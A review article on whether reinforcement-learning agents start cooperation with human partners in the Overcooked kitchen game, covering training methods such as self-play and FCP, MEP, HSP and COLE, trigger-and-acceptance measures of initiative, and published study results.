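# Do reinforcement-learning agents initiate cooperation with human partners, or leave it to them?

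## How cooperative agents are trained and tested with people

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that brought more reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents act in the same environment, so each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Much of the best-known work in this field concerns competitive games such as Go, Dota and StarCraft. Other work aims to build agents that can cooperate with a person on a common task, usually in a simple video game, for a shared score.

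Researchers have mostly judged cooperative agents by their team's score. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) object that a team can score well while its members hardly work together, and that earlier studies overlooked how the person and the agent interact. A score may also fail to show whether the person or the agent makes the first cooperative move, and whether the other responds, for reasons that depend on how the agents learn and what game they play.

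### Shared rewards, self-play and strangers

The standard mathematical model is the two-player cooperative Markov game. It has a set S of states, where a state describes the whole situation at one moment; a set of actions for each player; a transition function T, which gives the next state from the present state and the two players' actions; and a reward function R. The game is cooperative because both players receive the same reward, whoever did the work. Each player follows a policy, written π, which is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Their common aim is to maximise the expected discounted return,

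J(π₁, π₂) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ],

where a and b are the two players' actions at time t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. J takes both policies as inputs, so a policy that does very well with one partner can do badly with another.

In self-play, an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The training algorithm controls both players and looks for the pair of policies with the highest expected return, J, without considering how either policy would do with another partner. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without consulting each other. If they choose the same lever, they earn its value, which is 1 point for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A self-play agent settles on one of the nine and earns 1 point every time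 with its own copy. A second agent trained separately has probably settled on a different lever, so two such agents match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 points on average. The lever worth 0.9 is the better choice with a stranger because it is the only one that both players can single out.

A convention, such as driving on the left, is one of several workable ways to coordinate and succeeds only if both players follow it. Self-play agents acquire conventions that an outsider has had no chance to learn. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of working well with a partner the agent has not trained or practiced with. In Hu and colleagues' version, a designer has also prepared the partner to work with strangers. Human partners have had no such preparation, and later work with them uses the term more loosely, for any partner who is new to the agent.

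Planning for the other player's best reply does little harm in competitive games, even when that player makes mistakes. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 if its opponent makes a mistake. In the shared-reward tree, the agent aims for 8 points, but if its partner makes a mistake, both get 1, the worst result on the tree. Victories over human champions are therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with an ordinary person.

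### The kitchen game

Carroll and colleagues built the test the field still uses, a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked. Two cooks move about a kitchen laid out on a grid. To serve a soup, they must put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, fetch a dish, transfer the soup to it and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns 20 points, which both players receive in full. At every step a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or "interact" with whatever is in front, for instance by picking up an onion or setting it down. Each player and each counter space can hold only one object at a time. A test game commonly lasts 400 steps, about a minute. The game has no action for talking, so a player can propose something only by moving around the kitchen or moving objects.

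Two of the original game's five kitchens matter most for the question of initiative. In one of them, Forced Coordination, a counter separates the players. *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the ingredients and plates as being on the left and the pots and serving area on the right. Neither player can finish a soup alone. Each soup requires passing three onions and a dish across the counter, and the player on the left has to start all four handovers, so a player's position determines who makes the first move.

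Counter Circuit is a ring-shaped corridor around a long central counter, with the onions, pots, plates and serving area on different sides. One player can make soups alone by walking around the ring. Carroll and colleagues estimated that a person could score roughly 180 points this way, or nine soups, in a long game of about 1,200 steps. A pair can do better if one player sets onions on the middle counter and the other picks them up on the far side, next to the pots. But this helps only if the second player collects the onions; otherwise the first player has wasted the time spent putting them down.

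The terms for this difference come from multi-agent planning research. In *A Formal Analysis of Required Cooperation in Multi-agent Planning*, Zhang and Kambhampati (2014) examined what makes a problem impossible for a single agent to solve, and called such cases required cooperation. Biswas and colleagues apply the distinction to Overcooked. Forced Coordination requires cooperation. In Counter Circuit, cooperation is optional because one player can finish the task alone, though working together may be faster.

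### Self-play agents meet human partners

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people, recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk, playing in each kitchen. They discarded incomplete and very weak games, which left 12 to 17 long games per kitchen. They split these at random into two sets and used each set to train a model of human play by behaviour cloning, in which the model learns to predict a person's next action from the state of the game. They used one model as a training partner and the other as the human proxy, which stands in for people in tests.

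They then compared agents trained with different partners. Some learned by self-play. Others came from population-based training, in which three agents learned together and altered copies of the best replaced the worst. A third group learned with the first human model. The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves but far lower with the human proxy, where they struggled to match an agent that only imitated human play. The agents trained with a human model did much better. Because the proxy's own mistakes could have caused part of the drop, the researchers also trained an agent directly with the proxy to see how high a score was possible with that partner. The self-play agents scored well below that agent.

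Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with only one type of agent. The pattern held, though less strongly. The agent trained with a human model beat the other two in three kitchens and roughly equalled the better of them in the other two. The type of agent had a significant effect on reward (F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01), and the human-model agent scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = .01). This analysis excludes 41 games, partly because some participants kept getting in the agent's way to see what it would do. With all games included, the advantage over self-play was just short of significance (p = .06), so the comparison with real people is much less robust than the one with the proxy.

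The researchers' observations of the games, which they offer as speculation, are more relevant to initiative. In a kitchen called Coordination Ring, the self-play agents were "very headstrong". They kept to one direction for a given part of the task and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The human-model agent sometimes held its course and sometimes adapted to the person's route. People also learned the agents' habits as they played, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this is why the gap between agents shrank with real partners. If they are right, the self-play agents earned some of their reward because people adjusted to them.

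In most kitchens, an agent that began training with a competent human model never learned to play well. It relied on the model to earn the reward, which both players received. Carroll and colleagues avoided this by starting with self-play and gradually introducing the human model. They did not need to do this in Forced Coordination, where neither player earns anything unless both work.

Human proxies are also weakest in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, the two kitchens that matter most here. When paired with themselves, most of the behaviour-cloned models played about as well as an average person in the other three kitchens but significantly worse in these two. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) found the same split with its own models, trained on new recordings. Unlike people, these simple proxies also don't work out an agent's habits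 during a game. *ZSC-Eval* (2023) raises the general concern that the partners in a test may differ from those an agent meets in use. If a proxy fails to respond to an agent, or an agent fails to respond to a proxy, the same may not happen with people.

### Training against a population

Later methods used varied simulated partners instead of recordings of people. Four that recur in the literature are Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) and Cooperative Open-ended Learning (COLE). Biswas and colleagues describe all four as two-stage methods. The first stage uses self-play to build a set of simulated partners, called the partner population. The second uses reinforcement learning to train one final agent with partners drawn from that population, to maximize its average task reward across them. People then play with this final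 agent.

The methods differ mainly in how they make the population diverse:

- FCP, from Strouse and colleagues, runs self-play many times from different random starting points, which yields different conventions, and keeps early and half-trained versions of each partner to represent weaker players.
- MEP, which Zhao, Song and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, pays partners a bonus for actions that the population as a whole seldom takes in the same state.
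- HSP, from Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, gives partners randomly drawn private reward functions, so that one may care about tomatoes or about some other event in the kitchen more than about the score.
- COLE, from Li and colleagues, adds one agent at a time and trains each newcomer largely with those members of the population that cooperate badly with the rest.

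COLE fits the two-stage description only loosely, because its population and its final agent grow together.

In the FCP study, Strouse and colleagues made 32 self-play partners and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. In the second stage, they froze these partners and trained only the final agent. That agent had to adapt to partners that could not adapt to it, which in the researchers' words leaves it "prepared to follow the lead of human partners". So the aim was following, and they say nothing comparable about leading. Without the weaker versions of the partners, average deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game.

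In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with FCP agents delivered more soups than teams with self-play agents or agents trained on a human model (p < .001 for each comparison), and people preferred FCP agents as partners. FCP agents also divided their work between two pots about as evenly as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot. Zhao and colleagues later reported that MEP agents, averaged over the five kitchens, scored about as well with people as people did with each other.

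Agents trained with partners of varied skill and conventions could still fail with people. Yu and colleagues ran FCP in a kitchen where players could make onion soup or, with more walking, tomato soup. Every partner in the training population converged on onion soup. When a human partner began a tomato soup, the final agent added onions to the pot and ruined the order. The person had clearly started a joint task, but no training partner had ever started one like it. HSP's private rewards are a response to this failure.

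Researchers still use the same tests and baselines. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) reports results for the original five kitchens with human proxies, and *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) compares a newer method with self-play, FCP and MEP. Agents also still tend to score lower with people than with other agents, according to *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), which attributes the gap to participants' uneven experience with the game.

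### What a score leaves open

Carroll and colleagues used total reward over 400 steps as a proxy for the ability to coordinate, reasoning that high scores in Overcooked require good coordination. Zhao and colleagues used the same measure for the same reason. This reasoning is sound in Forced Coordination, where every 20 points represent four completed handovers, but not in Counter Circuit, where a soup may involve no handover.

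In Counter Circuit, a person may offer cooperation by putting an onion on the middle counter, only for the agent to walk around and fetch its own. The team still earns 20 points when the soup is delivered, even though the agent didn't take up the offer. Zhao and colleagues saw the opposite in games with people, where self-play agents had learned only to pass onions over the counter, and not to fetch a plate or deliver a soup. Such agents constantly offer cooperation, but the team delivers soup only if the person does the rest of the work.

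Whether an agent offers cooperation, whether it accepts its partner's offers, and whether the team scores well are three separate questions. Biswas and colleagues therefore count offers and their uptake separately from the reward, and they find teams with high rewards and little cooperation. In Counter Circuit, a score of 100 means five soups, which take fifteen onions. A team can reach that score whether its players pass all fifteen onions to each other across the middle counter or none of them.

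## What counts as initiating cooperation

To count offers separately from the score, researchers need a rule for recognising an offer in a game without speech. "Cooperation" also covers several kinds of behaviour that often occur together but can occur separately.

### Initiating, responding, adapting and influencing

A player initiates cooperation by doing something that gives the partner a useful next action. In Counter Circuit, a person can do this by putting an onion on the middle counter. The agent responds if it makes use of what the person did, for instance by picking up that onion and putting it in a pot.

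Adapting means changing strategy because of the partner's behaviour. Suppose the agent has been walking around the ring to fetch its own onions. If the person passes it a few and the agent then stays by the pots to collect more, it has adapted. An agent that always picks up any onion within reach can respond to many offers without adapting, because its strategy never changes. *Becoming Team Members* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and Neerincx, 2021) uses the term co-adaptation when both partners change through working together, over seconds to hours. The new behaviour does not have to last beyond the task.

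A player influences a partner by changing what the partner does, whether or not the player offers anything. The self-play agents in Coordination Ring, for example, influenced people a good deal by making them give way, but offered them nothing. *Beyond Partner Diversity*, which trains agents to steer their teammates, warns that steering can lead to efficient routines that not everyone on the team wants.

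Researchers also disagree about which player initiates a handover. *Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests pairs of large language models in a version of the kitchen where the players can talk. It defines initiating as recognising that one cannot go on alone and asking for help, and responding as acting on that request. If one cook asks for an apple and the other puts one on the counter, the cook who receives the apple is the initiator. Without speech, the first visible move would be putting the apple down, and an observer would credit the cook who did so.

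Sun and colleagues give each player one score for initiating and another for responding. Each is the share of required collaborations in which the request, or the response, moves the task forward. They judge progress against hand-written lists of correct actions. If a list has m actions, and a player has performed n actions of which D match the list in the right order, the player's progress is

(1 + β²)D / (m + β²n),

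where β sets how heavily superfluous actions count. With β = 1, a player who has correctly done the first three of five actions scores 6/8, or 0.75. A correct fourth action raises this to 0.89, and a useless one lowers it to 0.67. A request or response counts as correct if it raises the score.

This method suits their kitchens because a divider separates the players and only one of them knows the recipe. Each task therefore has a known number of necessary collaborations, which serves as the denominator. Counter Circuit has no necessary collaborations, so a measure of initiative there has to start from what the players do.

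### From game states to facts

Biswas and colleagues translate the game into STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971. A STRIPS problem has a set P of possible facts, a set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal G. The program stores each game state as a long list of numbers, and a function F turns that list into the set of facts that are true in the state, such as "the counter is empty", "the pot is ready" or "the soup has been served".

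Each action a becomes three sets of facts,

a = ⟨pre(a), add(a), del(a)⟩.

The preconditions, pre(a), must be true before the action can happen. The added facts, add(a), become true through the action, and the deleted facts, del(a), stop being true. A simple version of a handover looks like this:

| Action | Preconditions | Added facts | Deleted facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person puts an onion on the counter | The person holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter | The person holds the onion; the counter is empty |
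| The agent picks up the onion | The onion is on the counter; the agent's hands are empty | The agent holds the onion; the counter is empty | The onion is on the counter; the agent's hands are empty |

The person's action adds the fact that the agent's action needs. Biswas and colleagues call two actions by different players interdependent when the facts that one player adds are among the preconditions of the other player's later action. If player j acts at time t and player i acts k steps later, the condition is

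add(aⱼ, t) ⊆ pre(aᵢ, t+k), with i ≠ j.

Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver. Each such pair of actions involves a particular object, in this case the onion.

Taken literally, the formula requires every fact that the giver adds to be a precondition of the receiver's action. This requirement would not be met under a slightly fuller description of the kitchen, because putting down an onion also leaves the giver's hands empty, which the receiver's action doesn't require. The researchers' algorithm requires only that a precondition match one of the giver's effects.

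A trigger is an action whose effect could be the precondition of a partner's later action. Putting an onion on the shared counter is a trigger even if nobody touches the onion again. Acceptance is the partner's later action that uses the trigger, and a giver is a player whose trigger the partner has accepted. In an earlier version of their paper, Biswas and colleagues use "accept action" more loosely, for any action that a partner could have made possible, including picking up an onion that the player itself put on the counter.

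Two players could produce many interdependent actions by passing one onion back and forth. Biswas and colleagues exclude this with two conditions, which they check by following the object through the rest of the game:

- The interdependence must be goal-reaching, which means that the object's final state is part of the goal. An onion meets this condition if it ends up in a soup that the team delivers.
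- It must also be non-looping. The giver must not get the object back later in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it earlier in the same state.

Because of the words "in the same state", a player can pass a raw onion and later carry the soup that contains it. An interdependence that meets both conditions is constructive, meaning that the trigger and its acceptance contribute to the goal.

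Biswas and colleagues use these definitions to calculate four figures for a team: the number of constructive interdependencies, the number of non-constructive ones, the share of each player's activity that consists of triggers, and the share of those triggers that the partner doesn't accept. The basic unit of activity is a subtask, such as picking up a dish or placing an onion in a pot, and walking doesn't count as one.

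### The algorithm on a short game

The algorithm reads the record of a game twice. On the first pass, it lists the objects that the team delivered. On the second, it keeps a list of action effects for each player. At every step, it removes effects that no longer hold, such as an onion being on the counter once the onion is gone. It then compares the preconditions of each player's current action with the other player's list. When it finds a match, it checks whether the object reached the goal, whether the giver got it back, and whether the receiver had held it before.

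The invented game below takes place in Counter Circuit and produces one soup. It leaves out walking, and the only triggers counted are objects that a player puts on the middle counter.

| Move | What happens | How the algorithm classes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person puts onion A on the counter | Trigger |
| 2 | The agent picks up onion A and puts it in a pot | Acceptance, constructive |
| 3 | The person puts onion B on the counter | Trigger |
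| 4 | The agent picks up onion B and puts it in the pot | Acceptance, constructive |
| 5 | The person puts onion C on the counter | Trigger, never accepted |
| 6 | The agent fetches onion D from the dispenser, fills the pot and serves the soup | No match |
| 7 | The agent puts onion E on the counter | Trigger |
| 8 | The person picks up onion E | Acceptance, looping |
| 9 | The person puts onion E back on the counter | Trigger |
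| 10 | The agent picks up onion E and holds it until time runs out | Acceptance, looping |

At move 1, the algorithm adds the fact that onion A is on the counter to the person's list. The agent's pickup at move 2 depends on that fact, so the algorithm finds a match. The interdependence is constructive because onion A ended up in the delivered soup, the person never got it back raw, and the agent had not held it before. The same reasoning applies to onion B. At move 6, the agent takes an onion from the dispenser, which requires nothing from the person. Onion C stays on the counter, and that fact stays in the person's list.

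Onion E produces two matches, and both are looping. At move 8 the agent is the giver and later gets the raw onion back, and at move 10 the agent is the receiver and has already held it. If the person had kept onion E until the end, move 8 would have counted as irrelevant, since the onion would have gone neither back to the agent nor into a soup. The pseudocode also has a fourth, catch-all category, which should stay empty because any interdependence that isn't constructive has either looped or failed to reach the goal.

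The game contains two constructive and two looping interdependencies. The person made four triggers, of which the agent accepted three, and the agent made one, which the person accepted. The agent's acceptance rate is therefore 75%, but that includes its pointless recovery of onion E. If only constructive acceptances count, the rate is 50%. The team earned 20 points, the same as if the agent had fetched all three onions itself.

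### When an opportunity is not an offer

A trigger records that one player created an opportunity for the other, but not why. For example, an agent that is carrying an onion when a soup is ready has to put the onion down before it can fetch a dish, and the onion on the counter counts as a trigger. If the person leaves it there, the record shows an unaccepted offer, though the agent never meant to make one. If the person cooks it, the record shows constructive interdependence, even if the agent was about to come back for it.

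Biswas and colleagues consider a related problem in an invented search-and-rescue task. A nurse hands a medical kit to a police officer to free space in her inventory, begins treating a victim without it, then takes the kit back and uses it to finish the treatment. The exchange was useful, but it counts as looping under the basic rule because the kit returned to its first holder in the same state. They solve this by adding a label such as "passed-temporarily" to the kit's description. Somebody must then decide which transfers deserve the label by judging what each one was for, which can't be determined from the symbolic facts alone.

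When a player puts down an onion and then picks it up again, no interdependence arises, because the giver and the receiver must be different players. The count of constructive interdependencies is therefore correct, but the trigger stays on record as one that the partner failed to accept, even if the partner was walking towards the counter at the time. This does happen in practice. In simulated games, Biswas and colleagues noticed their human proxy retrieving soups that it had apparently put down itself.

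An agent cooking alone can also register as making an offer. The earlier version of the paper counts putting a third onion in the pot as an action that can interact with a partner's, because the partner could collect the finished soup. By that definition, an agent that did all the work itself would still produce a trigger with every soup. Any claim that agents make offers often or rarely therefore depends on which actions count as triggers.

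Stepping aside in a corridor raises the opposite problem. In Counter Circuit, two players who meet head-on can lose time unless one of them backs away. Backing away involves no object and is not one of the subtasks, so the measure doesn't count it. If an analyst added facts about which squares are empty, leaving a square would satisfy a precondition for the partner's next move, but so would nearly every ordinary step, and the number of triggers would rise sharply. None of these triggers could lead to constructive interdependence, because no object would pass from one player to the other and end up in a soup.

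Waiting is even harder to detect, because an agent that stands still so that the person can choose a task changes no facts. The same is true of a person who stands empty-handed at the counter, hoping that the agent will pass an onion. If the agent does pass one, the measure counts the agent as the initiator, although the person may have prompted the handover. Sun and colleagues would credit the person if they had asked for the onion in words.

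The record can also make a responsive player look unresponsive. An agent holding a dish cannot pick up an onion, and one whose pots are full has no immediate use for it. Rounds lasted 60 seconds in the games Biswas and colleagues ran with people, so an onion put down near the end could remain on the counter because time ran out. All these onions count as unaccepted. An acceptance rate would be more informative if it left out triggers that the partner had no chance to use. It would still miss an agent that responded sensibly to the person's supply of onions by fetching a dish.

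How often each player gives and receives is a poor guide to fairness. Onions travel only from the dispenser to the pots, so the player nearer the dispenser will usually be the giver, even when both players work equally hard. A person who gives much more often than they receive is therefore not necessarily contributing disproportionately, contrary to what Biswas and colleagues suggest in the earlier version of their paper.

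Constructive interdependence is a more reliable sign of cooperation than a trigger, because the partner used the object and it ended up in a soup. Even so, the handover may not have saved time, since the partner might have reached the dispenser just as quickly as the counter. To measure the benefit, a researcher would have to compare the game with a version without the handover.

The notation is also awkward for help that only speeds up the partner's work. In the search-and-rescue example, a nurse with a medical kit can treat a victim in 20 time steps, or in 100 if there is a fire in the room, so putting out the fire is useful but not necessary. Biswas and colleagues make it count by treating an extinguished fire as a precondition for the faster treatment. The result therefore depends on how the analyst describes the task as well as on what the players do.

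Movement could provide some evidence of intention. *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* compares robot movements that make the robot's intent clear with movements that match what a collaborator expects. Those that made intent clear led to more fluent collaboration. Movements planned only to reach the goal without a collision could harm coordination. Two handovers with the same symbolic record may therefore differ in how well the partner understands them, because the record omits movement.

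Questionnaires provide another check. After each round, Biswas and colleagues asked people whether their partner had tried to work with them and, separately, whether it had responded to their attempts. The answers were mildly favourable even though the game records contained little joint work. People may have noticed helpful behaviour that the counts missed, or they may have credited the agent with intentions it didn't have. Other surveys don't ask about initiative directly. The one in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* asks whether the agent adapted to the participant and whether it got in the way.

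### Who commits first

When players must agree on one of several plans, researchers can ask who settles on the plan first. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) uses a kitchen with three possible salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divider that neither player can cross, so the players must agree on which salad to make.

A player's commitment dates from its first pickup of an ingredient for whichever salad the team ends up plating. Earlier pickups count as exploration. The researchers then subtract the partner's commitment time from the agent's:

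Δt = T(agent) − T(partner).

A negative result means the agent committed first. Suppose the agent picks up lettuce at step 2, the person picks up a carrot at step 4, and the agent swaps its lettuce for a tomato at step 9. If they plate the tomato and carrot salad, the agent committed at step 9 and the person at step 4. The lead is +5, so the person led, even though the agent picked something up first.

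In this example, the measure shows that the agent gave up its own choice for the person's. A count of triggers would miss this, because neither player had to put anything on a shared counter. The measure also records waiting, since an agent that holds back until its partner has chosen will show a positive lead.

A drawback of the commit-first measure is that commitment depends on how the episode ends. If the agent picks up lettuce to propose a lettuce salad and the person insists on carrots, the agent's pickup is counted as exploratory. If neither gives way and they plate nothing, the analysis excludes the whole episode. The measure has no equivalent of an unaccepted trigger, which records an action by one player that the other didn't take up, so it cannot show how often a player's proposals fail.

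The order in which players commit to a recipe also doesn't establish influence. A person may have wanted the carrot from the start but had further to walk, so the agent would appear to lead someone who wasn't following. A late commitment could also mean that a player was waiting, slow or undecided. *NestRL* reduces the problem of distance by testing agents on both sides of the kitchen, and it supplements the order of commitment with more direct evidence. For example, it checks whether the partner's first ingredient belongs to the recipe the agent has chosen, and how soon the partner picks it up.

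A harder version of the kitchen has six salads, and each partner can make only two of them, but the agent doesn't know which two. It can pick up an ingredient, watch what the partner does, and change its choice. The researchers compare how quickly the partner acts when the agent's ingredient suits the partner and when it doesn't. A consistent difference is better evidence that the partner responds to the agent than the order of two pickups is. They also pair the agent with a partner that never acts, to see whether the agent will start without a cue. Picking up an ingredient to test the partner and later abandoning it is a deliberate first move, but under the commitment rule it counts as exploration.

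In these tests, teams succeeded about as often whichever player committed first, so leading is not necessarily better than following. The measure of who leads describes how the players settled on a plan, while the trigger measure describes whether one player's work made the other's possible. An agent could choose every recipe but never help with a handover in an optional-cooperation kitchen, or accept every onion while leaving all decisions to its partner.

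The names for these roles come from research on people working with robots. Van Zoelen and colleagues had people and a learning virtual robot clear rocks from around an earthquake victim, then looked for recurring patterns in recordings of their interactions. *NestRL* adapts patterns such as waiting for a partner to act, taking initiative and following. Human observers can use context that a rule about pickups leaves out, but their judgements depend on interpretation and are harder to apply to thousands of simulated games.

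### Idle time, fluency and shares of the work

Older measures come mainly from research on robots that share a workspace with people. Hoffman (2019), in *Evaluating Fluency*, defines fluency as the coordinated meshing of activities in a well-synchronised team. *Cyber-Physical Testbed for Human-Robot Collaborative Task Planning and Execution* (2019) gives working definitions of four common indicators:

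- Human idle time is the percentage of the task during which the person is inactive.
- Robot idle time is the same figure for the robot.
- Concurrent activity is the percentage during which both are active.
- Functional delay is the time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's, as a percentage of the whole task.

Functional delay comes closest to measuring a response. In the kitchen, it could be the time between the person putting an onion down and the agent reaching for it. It can be negative. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) points out that a robot may anticipate its partner and start moving before the partner has finished. But the delay is meaningful only when one action follows from the other, since two cooks making separate soups also have short gaps between their actions.

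Idle time doesn't show whether an agent is waiting usefully or failing to contribute. In an assembly task in *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot was idle for 30.8% of the time on average and the person for 24.3%. The robot spent much of its idle time waiting for the person to finish assembling parts. *MAD-TN* (2019) notes that an agent may have to wait because of a constraint in another part of the task. In Counter Circuit, an agent that makes soup alone and ignores every onion the person offers could have almost no idle time and a high rate of concurrent activity, and so score better than an agent that waits at the counter for the person's next onion.

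The task also affects these figures. *Grip-that-there* (2021) compared several ways of dividing work between a person and a robot. With all but one, concurrent activity was higher in a task that tied the partners' actions together than in one that let them work separately. The researchers suggest that the slower robot left fewer opportunities for simultaneous work in the separate task. Concurrent activity may therefore change because of the robot's speed or the layout of the work, even when neither partner's willingness to cooperate has changed.

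Measuring each player's share of the work shows whether one player does most of a particular job. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) counts how many dishes the person and the agent each deliver in Overcooked. People tended to take over deliveries and leave the onions to the agent, with no observable change in the team's performance. A person who delivers every dish may depend on an agent that fills every pot or may have made every soup alone, and the delivery count would be the same either way.

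Biswas and colleagues criticise measures of contribution for leaving out how one player's actions depend on the other's, and measures of idle time and fluency for depending heavily on the layout and the task. Their own measure includes the dependence between players' actions, but it is also affected by the layout and the task. In the earlier version of their paper, they acknowledge that most Overcooked kitchens offer too few opportunities for coordination to test the measure properly. Even two willing players will produce few triggers in a kitchen without a convenient shared counter, so comparisons between agents are most reliable when they play in the same kitchen, with the same partners and for the same length of time.

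## How often agents offer cooperation and take up a partner's offers

The most direct evidence comes from Biswas and colleagues, who counted triggers and acceptances for agents trained with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. Their study changed a good deal between versions. In the February 2025 version, they paired the agents with a human proxy in Counter Circuit and compared how often each side made offers. A June 2025 revision reports games with people. The final version, published in March 2026 at the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) conference, focuses on how agents respond to their partners.

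When cooperation was optional in the games with people, the agents left between 70% and 98% of the person's triggers unused. There is much less evidence on how often agents make offers themselves, and it doesn't show that they rarely do.

### Offers to a simulated partner

The February 2025 version compares the two sides by their trigger shares, meaning the percentage of each player's subtasks that were triggers. Biswas and colleagues found these shares in Counter Circuit:

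| Agent | Agent's trigger share | Human proxy's trigger share |
|---|---|---|
| COLE | 32.67% | 34.64% |
| MEP | 29.8% | 37.6% |
| HSP | 21.8% | 39.8% |
| FCP | 39.75% | 31.75% |

Three of the four agents had a lower trigger share than their proxy partner, though COLE's was only two percentage points lower. FCP's share was higher than the proxy's. Triggers made up more than a fifth of subtasks even for HSP, which had the lowest share, so it is too strong to say that the agents rarely trigger cooperation.

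The figures may also overstate how much cooperation the agents offered, because Biswas and colleagues counted filling a pot as a trigger in this version. This may inflate the proxy's figures too, but the effect would be larger for whichever player cooked more.

Shares also don't show which player made more offers. Suppose an agent completes 100 subtasks in a game, 22 of them triggers, while its slower partner completes 40, 16 of them triggers. The agent's share is 22% and the partner's is 40%, but the agent made more offers. A reader would need the number of triggers each player made per game to compare the two.

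Biswas and colleagues concluded from this version that the human bears the burden of initiating cooperation. They relied partly on a second measure, the number of handovers in which a player gave, divided by the number in which it received. A ratio below 1 means the player received more often than it gave.

In a team of two, the agent's ratio of giving to receiving should be the reciprocal of the proxy's, because whenever one gives, the other receives. If the agent gives twice as often as it receives, its ratio is 2 and the proxy's is 1/2. The two ratios for any single game therefore multiply to 1, but the reported ratios for HSP agents and the proxy multiply to 0.41.

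Averaging over several games can't explain a product that low, because the average of positive ratios multiplied by the average of their reciprocals is always at least 1. For example, if the agent gives four objects and receives one in the first game, then gives one and receives four in the second, its ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. The proxy's ratios are 0.25 and 4, with the same average, so the product of the two averages is about 4.5.

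A more plausible cause is how the researchers handled games in which only one player handed over objects. If the agent gives nothing and receives three objects, its ratio is 0, while the proxy's is 3 divided by 0, which is undefined. Dropping the undefined ratio but keeping the 0 lowers the agent's average without raising the proxy's. With one such game and one even game, the agent's average would be 0.5 and the proxy's would be 1, for a product of 0.5. Or the researchers may have counted the two players' handovers by slightly different rules.

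Even a correct ratio would be poor evidence about initiative. A player counts as a giver only when the partner accepts, so an agent that put down ten onions for a partner who ignored them would have a ratio of 0. A low ratio can therefore mean that the agent offered little or that the proxy didn't respond. The trigger shares are better evidence because they include offers that the partner didn't take up, and they differ modestly and inconsistently between the agents and the proxy.

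### How the claim about offers changed

In the June 2025 revision, Biswas and colleagues asked how far agents initiate cooperation in teams with people, and answered that agents "seldom initiate interdependencies themselves" in any setting. But the tables in that revision give trigger shares only for the agents' partners, so the reported figures don't establish this claim, though it may well be true.

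In the AAAI version, Biswas and colleagues ask three research questions: whether agents adapt to partners who initiate cooperation, how much cooperation appears in teams with people, and how the two kitchens differ. They no longer state that agents seldom initiate cooperation. They do say that agents fail to "induce" cooperative behaviour, which could mean making offers, accepting them, or both. The tables in this version also lack a trigger share for agents playing with people.

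The published evidence is therefore mainly about how agents respond to a partner's offers. The February comparison is still the only one that measures both sides' offers in the same games, and it used a simulated human partner.

### A partner that keeps offering

To test agents' responses under controlled conditions, Biswas and colleagues wrote a program to play one half of the onion-passing strategy in Counter Circuit. This scripted partner only put onions on the middle counter. The agent's role was to pick them up, put them in a pot and serve the soup. This is an easy test of responsiveness because the partner repeats the same offer throughout the game.

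The published results are as follows, with interdependencies given as averages per game:

| Agent | Team reward | Constructive interdependencies | Non-constructive interdependencies | Partner's triggers left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 36 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 88.88% |
| MEP | 43.33 | 0.83 | 1.67 | 75.55% |
| HSP | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% |
| FCP | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 100% |

The AAAI version gives MEP 1.83 constructive interdependencies in its text but 0.83 in its table. The June revision has 1.834 in both places, so 0.83 is probably a misprint.

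COLE and MEP agents mostly fetched their own onions instead of using their partners'. At 20 points and three onions per soup, the MEP team's reward of 43.33 corresponds to 6.5 onions. If 1.83 of those came from the partner, the agent fetched more than two thirds of its onions from the dispenser while others lay on the counter. The COLE team used an average of 5.4 onions per game, and the agent took at most 0.6 of them from its partner.

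HSP and FCP agents failed differently, as their teams delivered no soups. Both kinds of agent can cook in Counter Circuit, where they averaged 41 and 23 points with people. A preference for working alone would have produced soups and unused onions, as it did for COLE and MEP. Something about this partner stopped HSP and FCP agents from playing the game at all. The partner may have blocked the corridor, or the growing row of onions may have been a situation the agents never met in training. The 100% figures reflect real failures to cooperate, but they are weak evidence that these agents notice offers and decline them.

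These teams had a small number of non-constructive interdependencies, which is odd because the HSP and FCP agents used nothing their partner put down. Most likely, the agents occasionally put an object on the counter and the scripted partner picked it up. If so, the agents made a few offers, intended or not, even in games where they achieved nothing else.

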